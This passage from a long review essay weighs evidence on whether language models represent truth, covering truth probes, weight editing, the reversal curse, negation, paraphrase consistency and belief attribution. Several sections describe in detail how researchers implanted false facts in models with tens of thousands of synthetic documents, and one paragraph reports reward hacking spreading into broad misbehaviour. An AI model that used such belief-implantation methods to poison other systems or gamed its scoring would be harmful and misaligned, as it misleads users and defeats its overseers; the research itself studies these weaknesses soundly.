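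The evidence best fits a view between the engineer's and the strongest claims for truth directions. For simple and familiar facts, hidden states show whether a statement agrees with the answer the model's training favours for its subject. This is more than word association, because the signal survives negation and transfers from numbers to Spanish vocabulary. But as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, the signal might well be wrong wherever the training text is consistently wrong. Researchers can tell whether it tracks truth or agreement with the text only by testing statements where the two differ.

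### Elections and court cases

None of these studies reports a test of "Trump won the 2024 election" against "Trump lost the 2024 election", so what follows is an illustration. If the formula from Bürger and colleagues holds for elections, the two sentences would have the hidden states

$$\mu+t_G+t_P\quad\text{and}\quad\mu-t_G-t_P$$

in a model whose training text reported Trump's win. In a model trained on reports of a Harris victory, the signs would be the other way round. Either way, the two sentences could have a high cosine similarity, as in the earlier toy case.

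"Lost" is an opposite of "won" and not a grammatical negation, so the closest tested case is "larger" and "smaller". In Llama 2 13B, the directions from false to true statements were roughly opposite for the two words, while Llama 2 70B had a shared direction. In a smaller model, a probe trained on sentences with "won" might therefore label true sentences with "lost" as false and false ones as true.

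A fair test would use twelve sentences, six of them true, covering the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 with both main candidates and both verbs. "Won" and "Trump" would each appear in three true sentences and three false ones, so no single word would indicate whether a sentence is true. Researchers could train a probe on statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, then check whether it sorts the twelve correctly. The full test would need a model with a training cut-off after November 2024. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have earlier cut-offs, so they could be tested only on 2016 and 2020.

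The most informative test sentence would be "Trump won the 2020 election". It is false, but many people have written it, and "Trump", "won" and "election" often occur together. If a probe marked it as false, that would be evidence that the probe isn't just tracking which words occur together or whether a sentence is often repeated. The probe could still be tracking agreement with the corpus as a whole, which includes a large body of reporting that Biden won.

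The engineer's invented court case is a harder example. Most of these studies used facts that the models very likely knew, but an invented case doesn't appear in the training text. A probe that can detect a wrong capital might find no signal for a case the model has learned nothing about.

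## Training models on altered facts

Researchers can replace one fact that a model has learned and compare the model before and after, though they cannot train a model on the news that would have followed a different result in the 2024 election. They either edit the weights directly, so that the model completes a particular sentence differently, or train the model further on documents that present an invented fact as real. Further training is closer to the engineer's Trump example, because the model learns the invented fact from text, as it would learn the result of an election.

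### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In the best-known early example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains how the method works. A weight matrix $W$ inside the network turns an incoming vector, the key, into an outgoing one, the value. The key $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower produces a value that leads later layers towards "Paris". The researchers find a value $v_*$ that leads towards "Rome" instead, and add a matrix $\Delta$ to the weights so that

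$$(W+\Delta)\,k_*\approx v_*.$$

The simplest matrix that does this is

$$\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{\lVert k_*\rVert^2}.$$

With this choice, the output for any other key $k$ shifts by $(v_*-Wk_*)$ multiplied by $k_*\cdot k/\lVert k_*\rVert^2$. The output for a key at right angles to the tower's key doesn't shift, while the output for a key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it shifts half as much towards Rome as the tower's does. Meng and colleagues' version also takes into account which keys the layer usually receives, which limits such side effects. So the edit depends on the directions of vectors, and it changes the location the model outputs for the tower.

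*Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares which internal features are active before and after the same relocation. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church replaced features for French history. The change therefore went beyond a single output word, although these features might just be active whenever the word "Rome" is about to occur.

Edits of this kind work in only one direction. In an example from Meng and colleagues, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is probably because a sentence that starts from Seattle produces a different key in the formula.

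A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but should not change its age. Some cases are harder to decide. The instructions for human raters in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) give the top mark for consistency with the old facts to a passage that puts the Champ de Mars in Paris, near the Eiffel Tower, even though the passage contradicts the edit.

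Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it, which they call ripple effects. In the election case, a model edited to say that Harris won in 2024 should also stop naming JD Vance as vice president. Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to change related facts.

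Mácha used editing failures to argue that models cannot adequately represent whole propositions, but the editing method may be at fault. A single edit changes the model's response to one key, while people usually learn that something has moved from several reports that also mention the consequences.

### How far a learned fact spreads

Ordinary training can also leave a fact usable in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They paired names and descriptions at random, so nothing else in the training text could link them. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when the prompt gave the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

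More data does not necessarily solve this. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that the problem remains after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare in any corpus. Training on reversed text as well, with names kept intact, helped considerably. The training objective also matters. On one reversal test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model trained to fill in gaps scored about 80%, while Llama, trained to predict the next token, scored 0%.

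The reversal curse is good evidence for the sceptic. "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Barrington" have the same content, so a model that had stored this content in a general form should be able to recall it when given either Barrington or the film. People have a milder version of this problem, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards. The reversal curse hardly matters for the 2024 election, because a vast number of pages in the training text name Trump both before and after the presidency is mentioned.

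Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that models can also learn a fact that no single training example reveals. They trained models further on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, and three are usually enough to fix its location. After this training, a model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it without seeing the distances again.

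This shows that a model can combine many separate training examples into a conclusion that none of them states. The model might have done so without using a map, by matching the numbers to distances from Paris that it had already seen in text. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

### Forty thousand documents about something that didn't happen

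The most thorough study of planted facts is *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). They planted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started with a description of several paragraphs of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised documents of each type. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, or 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop Llama from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations.

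One of the altered facts is a vote result. In August 2022, about 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The documents said voters had approved it by 52% to 48%, credited high turnout in rural counties and described the ban that followed.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried two other ways of planting the same facts. They gave an unaltered model the most convincing of 20 instructions written to make it accept the fact, and they used AlphaEdit, a later method related to Meng and colleagues' editing method. The table shows how well facts of differing plausibility lasted when planted with documents.

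| Kind of planted fact | Number | Example | When challenged | Strictest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some gave way | Detected them |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Event before the training cut-off | 5 | Kansas voters approved the amendment | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
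| Event after the training cut-off | 5 | The US tariffs of April 2025 never took effect | Mostly held | Missed all |

The last row is the weakest evidence. The original model already treated many of these events as plausible, and at least one of them, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used the planted facts by asking questions that didn't mention them. One planted fact was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F; the normal temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for smart oven software, safety rules for bakery kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false account, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

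Training on documents and instructing the model both worked well on these questions, except when the facts were obviously false. AlphaEdit did badly. The documents were all in English, but the planted facts also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Using more varied documents, even without increasing their number, greatly improved results on distant questions but had little effect on direct ones. That helps explain why weight editing has poor ripple effects, since an edit resembles one sentence repeated many times.

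### Resistance to argument

Slocum and colleagues then told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on the Kansas documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the model that had only received instructions switched to the real result. In a four-turn debate with another language model, the trained model defended the false result by citing rural turnout, as the documents had.

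Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3 32B, a model designed to reason before answering, switched between the altered fact and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. One text gave 350°F as the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

The obviously false facts were less stable. After training on the gravity documents, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. When the model compared full accounts of the true and false versions, it rarely preferred an obviously false one. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the trained model would hold the fact, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. The model's other knowledge therefore affects how firmly it holds a planted fact, as one would expect if it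 stores planted facts among related ones.

A model might also act as if a claim were true without accepting it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling the original model to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to examine its answers. It also gave up the false claim more often than the trained model when a wrong answer would cause real harm, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the cut-off. These differences make pretence a less likely explanation for the trained model's behaviour but do not rule it out.

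Models that learn to exploit flaws in how a task is scored can start to misbehave in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to break this link by training models on documents that presented such exploits as acceptable. The models then described the exploits favourably, but later training on tasks with flawed scoring still made them misbehave broadly. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add new associations predictably but struggles to override old ones. Their documents concerned what is acceptable rather than what happened, so the result may not apply fully to a vote count. It still shows that a model can answer questions in line with a planted belief while an older association governs how it learns.

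### Planted facts in the hidden states

The most direct evidence for the invariance reading comes from the hidden states. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on each altered model's hidden states for 200 statements about unrelated subjects, such as companies, artists and plants. They then applied the probes to the planted claims and the facts those claims had replaced. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes tended to label the planted claim true and the real fact false.

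Changing the text about a subject moved the hidden state for a claim about it from the side of the model's other false statements to the side of its true ones. Random differences between two sets of weights would not produce this pattern. The result contradicts the version of the invariance reading in which the training can vary.

The probes gave similar results for the model that had only received instructions, even though that model dropped the claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe may therefore detect claims that the current context supports as well as claims that the model would maintain under pressure.

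Slocum and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, and added 20 facts they had not planted. For each of these 60 claims, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate the planted falsehoods from everything else. Because some of the planted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising material from invented documents. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, as the table shows.

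The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that the probe detects. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The invented documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their tone.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different measure. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3 8B on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. They then translated hidden states from the middle layers into the words those states made more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when a copy processed an answer based on a falsehood it had not been trained on, but not when the answer was based on the false fact it had been trained on. The training had changed the model's response to one claim without removing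 its general ability to recognise falsehoods.

After training on documents about a single false fact, the same copies did largely lose the ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The original model could separate real things from Hogwarts and from names the researchers had just made up, such as the Ondari River. A model can therefore treat an invented name as invented without having read anything about it, which bears on the engineer's fictitious court case.

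### What the Kansas documents changed

The planted vote result is strong evidence that a model can represent content. The model applied the result to questions that were not in the documents, rejected the incompatible real result and gave reasons for the planted one. It was also clearly wrong about a particular vote in a particular state, and Coelho Mollo and Millière require a theory of content to explain error. If the model's internal states concerned only which words go together, it would be hard to say what it was wrong about, since it closely matched the words of its latest training text.

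The same result weakens the claim that models track the world. The hidden states changed because the training documents changed, even though the vote itself did not. True reports of a different result would presumably have changed the model in the same way, but the training included no check of the documents against the vote.

A person who read thousands of such reports, and no denials, would probably believe them too. But Slocum and colleagues also tried putting a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, the warning also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief only in the obviously false facts. It also made little difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none.

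When Slocum and colleagues asked the models directly whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were not. So the models could judge the documents but made little use of that ability while learning from them. A careful human reader would do better. This failure is a more serious problem for tracking than the fact that false documents can mislead a model.

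Slocum and colleagues found one change that kept the model from adopting the false facts. They trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false account was true, then tested it without the instruction. They suggest that the model associated what it learned with a role it was playing, so its ordinary answers did not change. This fits the idea that models learn to keep track of who is speaking because this helps them predict text.

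After the rest of its training, the model was also trained on an unusually large number of documents that agreed with one another, in the tens of thousands. For the more plausible facts, between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough, but on the web many true reports would contradict a false report of a statewide result.

### The same corpus with one capital changed

Slocum and colleagues compared a model trained on false documents with the original model. Comparing it with a model trained on equally many true documents would match the engineer's two worlds more closely. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using statements about capital cities. They trained copies of the same model on text that was identical except for the target statements, which named either the true capital or a false one, as in "The capital of France is Berlin".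 They trained another copy on the true version with a different random seed to measure how much two truthfully trained models disagree.

In one comparison, a model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.4 percentage points after training on false statements. The score of a control copy trained on true statements fell almost as far, to within 0.3 points of the first, so most of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood.

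After training on 1,000 statements about each capital, the models gave the false capital a higher score than the true one in nearly every direct test. Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models also acted on the false capital, using a game in which a fixed program had to find the capital among eight city cards. The program asked the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picked the card that best fitted the answers. For any two cities, exactly four of the questions listed one but not the other, so a single wrong answer could not change the result.

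| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False card picked: true training / false training | Right card picked: true training / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B almost always named the false capital when completing a sentence, but it led the program to the true one in 88% of games. The program's tolerance for wrong answers explains only part of this gap. On single questions that distinguished between the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true facts.

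Training on short statements of one kind seems to have changed how the models complete similar statements much more than it changed what they can work out about France's capital. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models need to train on varied documents before a fact affects their answers to distantly related questions. A direct question is therefore a poor test of what a model has learned, and these results do not settle what the models believe about France.

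A model can also switch to the false card in a game while still assigning the true capital a higher probability. After training on a smaller set of 500 statements, the smallest Qwen model still assigned the true capital a higher probability in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the right card to the false one.

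### When the sources disagree

Real training text usually contains conflicting claims. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour correct solutions when wrong ones are equally common. The study trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

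The obvious measure would compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, but it is misleading. Suppose that a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half among ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats each error by ten to one, even though the model has no overall preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that could have occurred:

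$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the correct answers. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the same model scored 48.8%, again showing no preference. In a separate experiment with another false rule, the correct answers kept a small advantage. In larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, errors that followed a learnable pattern lowered the score to about 43%.

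This supports the worry that Ravfogel and colleagues' random errors were easier to spot than the shared story of people who deny an election result. The election may be a harder case than mathematics, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic but can't work out from a rule who won in 2024. If true and false reports were equally common, a model could favour the true ones only because they fitted better with the rest of its training text, such as reports of who was inaugurated.

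Tian and Rizoiu also used falsehoods that people had actually spread. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on either 100 passages from the posts, corrected versions of those passages, or neutral text. They then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly using prompts that didn't mention arson.

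The copies trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for copies trained on the corrected versions and 1 for copies trained on neutral text. These counts are small and varied a good deal between training runs. The models often repeated the claim about arrests without the figure of 183. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct figure of 24 into the training text but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the models still produced the claim that police had arrested people for arson.

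## Whether answers stay consistent under negation, rewording and false premises

In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, a model can name one capital when it completes a sentence and point to another in a card game, so it helps to compare several answers about the same fact.

Someone who knows that Trump won the 2024 election will also deny that he lost, name Harris as the loser and give the same result however the question is worded. A system that had learned only which words tend to follow others could easily get one of these answers right and another wrong, because the wording differs even though the same event determines every answer.

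### A claim and its denial

Suppose researchers ask a model whether "Trump won the 2024 election" is true, and look at the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The share that goes to "yes" can serve as the model's probability for the claim. They then ask about "Trump did not win the 2024 election". Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the probabilities should satisfy

$$P(\text{Trump won})+P(\text{Trump did not win})=1.$$

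In a made-up example, a model might give the first claim a probability of 0.97 and the second 0.10, which sum to 1.07. The extra 0.07 could come from a slight tendency to answer "yes" to any question, which would raise both numbers.

Philosophers often use bets to show what is wrong with such numbers. A gambler who accepted them would pay 97 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Trump won, and 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he didn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the gambler spends $1.07 to get back $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes defining understanding in language models as a limit on such losses.

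A model can pass the test of whether its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1 without having the facts right. A model that gave 0.03 to "Trump won" and 0.97 to "Trump did not win" would pass, and so would a model that gave 0.5 to every statement.

The same idea applies when one claim implies another, so "Trump won by two points" can't be more probable than "Trump won". *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies it to text classifiers, where the probabilities of narrow labels should add up to the probability of the broad label that contains them. None of these rules applies to the probability of a sentence as a piece of text, because a text can contain both a claim and its denial, or neither.

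### Robins, birds and the word "not"

Early language models did very badly with negation. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested two versions of BERT on sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", comparing the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" as endings. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the plain sentences and none of the negated ones.

Ettinger took these sentences from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues recorded people's brain responses as they read. One response, which is stronger for unexpected words, was weaker for "bird" than for a true ending after "A robin is not a". "Bird" was therefore the more expected ending, as it was for BERT. The readers presumably knew that robins are birds, so someone can fail to predict the true ending and still know the fact.

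People rarely write "A robin is not a tree", so training a network to predict text does little to make "tree" probable after "A robin is not a". Ettinger also tried 16 sentences from a later experiment, half of them chosen to sound natural. One was "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", which could end in "easy" or "difficult". The larger BERT gave the true ending a higher probability in all the natural negated sentences and in none of the unnatural ones. Each group had only a few sentences, but the contrast suggests that BERT had learned how people use "not" in familiar remarks rather than a general rule for it.

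In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into thousands of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the largest set, about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT model gave the same top answer to both versions 45% of the time, and ELMo, an older model, did so up to 89% of the time.

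They then trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of plain and negated sentences, such as "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad". It memorised the sentences it saw. But when it had seen only the plain sentences about a subject, it completed only about 20% of the negated ones correctly, and it did no better on plain sentences when it had seen only the negated ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled new ones with 100% accuracy.

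This gives the sceptic some support, because predicting text had not taught a small network how "not" changes a claim. It also counts against the engineer's suggestion that encoding truth in vectors is close to mathematically impossible, because the same kind of network, with the same kind of vectors, learned to do it on this artificial language once the training rewarded it.

### One fact in nine wordings

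A model should also name the same television channel when completing "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on". For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a show and its channel. That is about nine wordings per relation. They made the task easier by limiting the models to plausible answers, such as the channels in the database.

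The consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. BERT and related models scored between 50% and 61%. For example, if seven of nine wordings of a fact get one answer and the other two both get a second answer, 22 of the 36 possible pairs agree (21 among the seven and 1 between the other two), which is 61%.

The best model answered the standard wording correctly for about 49% of facts, but answered every wording correctly for only about 29%. The larger BERT answered at least one wording correctly for about 66% of facts, compared with 48% for the standard wording. Some of that difference must be luck, since more wordings give the model more chances to guess. It may also mean that the model can give some facts only when the prompt uses certain phrases, which would resemble the reversal curse.

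Elazar and colleagues compared models with a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation. Asked which channel aired a show, it would name the same channel every time. The program is 100% consistent and 23% accurate. Consistency therefore can't show that a model's answers are true, though it can rule out some explanations of the model's success, such as reliance on one memorised sentence. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false reports of the Kansas vote was wrong in a similarly consistent way.

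Consistency and accuracy tend to improve together. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text, from 1 million tokens to about 30 billion, and found that models trained on more text were more accurate and answered more consistently across paraphrases. We would expect this if training gradually connected different wordings to the same fact, but higher accuracy alone would also make a model's answers more consistent.

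### Negated questions in newer models

Newer models still make the mistake with "not", which researchers have known about since 2019. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were no better at negation than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, until developers trained them to follow instructions. It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when prompts used simple negation.

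Yoon and colleagues found that models often repeat their original answer when a question is negated. They used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which almost any city except Madrid would be correct, and counted only those that a model had answered correctly without "not". Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Llama 3.1 8B in 71%. Among three Gemma 3 models, the rate fell from 61% in the smallest to 37% in the largest.

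When the models did change their answer, they almost always gave another of the right type, such as a different city. So their answers reflected both the subject of the question and the fact that it had changed. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction for very different questions. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

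The shift weakened the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative, such as Paris. This differs from a common account of how people process negation, in which they first recall that Madrid is the capital and then use that fact to exclude it. If the models worked that way, greater confidence in the fact should help them avoid answering "Madrid". Instead, they repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, because a shift of a given size is less likely to overcome strong support for "Madrid".

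This is some of the best behavioural evidence for the sceptic, because the models had the relevant fact but did not use it as its content requires. A model with this weakness could answer "Trump" to both "Who won the 2024 election?" and "Who did not win the 2024 election?". But people rarely ask for something that isn't the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, as a person might. Asking whether "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true would test more directly whether a model contradicts itself.

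The failures also don't show that the models lack information about negation, because the attention that Zhou and colleagues identified in later layers can override that information.

### Getting every version right

The strongest models now get nearly all simple questions right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models do so every time. Its 544 prompts are in groups of four, each made up of close variants of one easy task. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front do not have steam rising from them.

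The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When credit required a right answer on every variant and every repeated attempt, these five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Small error rates add up under this rule. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right $0.97^4$, or about 89%, of the time. For some weaker models, the strict score was far lower than the share of groups in which they could succeed at least once, by as much as 80 percentage points.

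These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved considerably on the exam over the previous six months.

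The exam mostly tests small tasks such as counting and following instructions, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would change its account of an election. It does show that BERT's weak consistency is a poor guide to how consistent current models are, and that even the best models sometimes fail at a task they can do.

### Users with false beliefs

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether 24 models could distinguish what is true from what someone believes, using 1,000 statements, half of them true and half altered to be false. If a user writes "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that?", the correct answer is yes, even though the claim is false.

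*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. For older models, the figure was 38.6%. When the belief was false, the models often answered no, or corrected the user instead of answering. The newer models had an average accuracy of about 91% when checking the facts, for both true and false statements.

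Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o confirmed that users held the beliefs they stated 98.2% of the time when the beliefs were true and 64.4% when they were false. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models averaged 95% on false beliefs held by someone else, such as "Mary", compared with 62.6% on the user's own. Changing the question from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%.

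The models also had trouble with the verb "know". Someone can believe that Harris won the 2024 election, but nobody can know it, because she lost. Dolan reports that when users claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction.

EMSNow's *LLMs like ChatGPT can’t tell the difference between beliefs and facts* quotes Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in Madrid who did not take part in the study, as saying that the results "expose a structural weakness in language models". Later work suggests that the weakness is shallower. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models the same statements with 18 different expressions of belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt"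 the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that the models instead judge whether the claim is true. This would account for the reversal, since a model that checks the facts will tend to agree that a user doubts a claim if the claim deserves doubt. In 43% of a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked the claim. When they did this on false claims, they answered correctly 25% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. Nguyen and Salim then told the models either to check the facts or not to. The table gives accuracy on false claims.

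| How the user expresses the belief | No added instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A single instruction would be unlikely to have this effect if the models could not represent a user's belief separately from the facts. An intervention on Llama 3.1 8B supports the explanation. Nguyen and Salim reduced the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. The model then confirmed that the user held a false belief in 71% of cases, up from 59%, while its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The intervention had small, mixed or no effects in the other nine models, and the study included no closed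 models.

This failure counts somewhat against the no-truth-marker reading. The question "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" contains its own answer, so a system that only copied from the prompt would be equally accurate whether X was true or false. The models' accuracy depended heavily on whether X was true, so they must have used information that wasn't in the prompt. That information could be a representation of truth, or a measure of how familiar or probable the claim is as text, which is the alternative that Marks and Tegmark had to rule out for their probes.

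### Prompts that contradict the training text

BERT often gave too little weight to what it had learned, whereas the models in the belief test gave it too much. Kassner and Schütze took questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly and put a wrong answer and a question mark in front, as in "Talk? Birds can". BERT then answered "talk". With such words added, it got between 30% and 100% of these questions wrong, depending on the question set. Most of the drop in accuracy remained when 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", separated the word from the question.

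"Talk?" contains no information about birds, so it should not have changed BERT's answer. A randomly chosen word usually lowered accuracy much less, which suggests that BERT was combining a learned association with whatever related word was nearby. This behaviour fits the engineer's picture of a language model well.

A prompt that states a rule is different, because following it can be the right thing to do. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests models as robots that deal with people in everyday situations. In one part, the prompt states which norms apply, and the researchers then reverse them. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones. The models could not have done this by relying on what people usually do. The figure leaves out cases where a model failed under the original norms, so it doesn't measure how often models follow such rules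 overall.

The people in a household decide what its norms are, so a prompt can settle them. No prompt can settle who won the 2024 election. Whether a model should go along with a premise that contradicts its training therefore depends on what the user is asking for. Four requests show the difference:

- If a user asks for a story in which Harris wins in 2024, the model should follow the premise throughout. A Trump inauguration in the last chapter would be a mistake.
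- If a user asks who would have become vice president if Harris had won, the answer is Tim Walz, her running mate. The model has to change one fact and those that depend on it, but keep others, such as Joe Biden's presidency until January 2025.
- If a user asks what President Harris said in her 2025 inaugural address, the model should say that there was no such speech. A fluent summary would be a hallucination.
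- If a model's training cut-off was in mid-2024 and a user supplies a reliable news report of Trump's victory, the model should rely on the report, even if its training text made a Harris win look likely.

If a test scored responses only by agreement with the training text, the right responses to the first two requests would count as errors, and if it scored them only by agreement with the prompt, the invented speech would count as correct. Either kind of agreement is evidence that a model represents the facts only if the test also varies what the user wants.

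Slocum and colleagues instructed some models, only in the prompt, to accept a false fact. These models come close to passing such a test, since they applied the fact to distantly related questions but tended to drop it when told to answer from common sense. People handle suppositions in roughly the same way, working out the consequences and then setting the supposition aside. This would be hard to do without some separation between what the prompt supposes and what the model learned in training.

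There is less evidence on how reliably the strongest models handle false premises. Kelly and colleagues started from five kinds of widely shared failure, including questions with false premises, but only 8 of the exam's 544 prompts are in its category for cause, effect and hypothetical situations.

### How consistent people are

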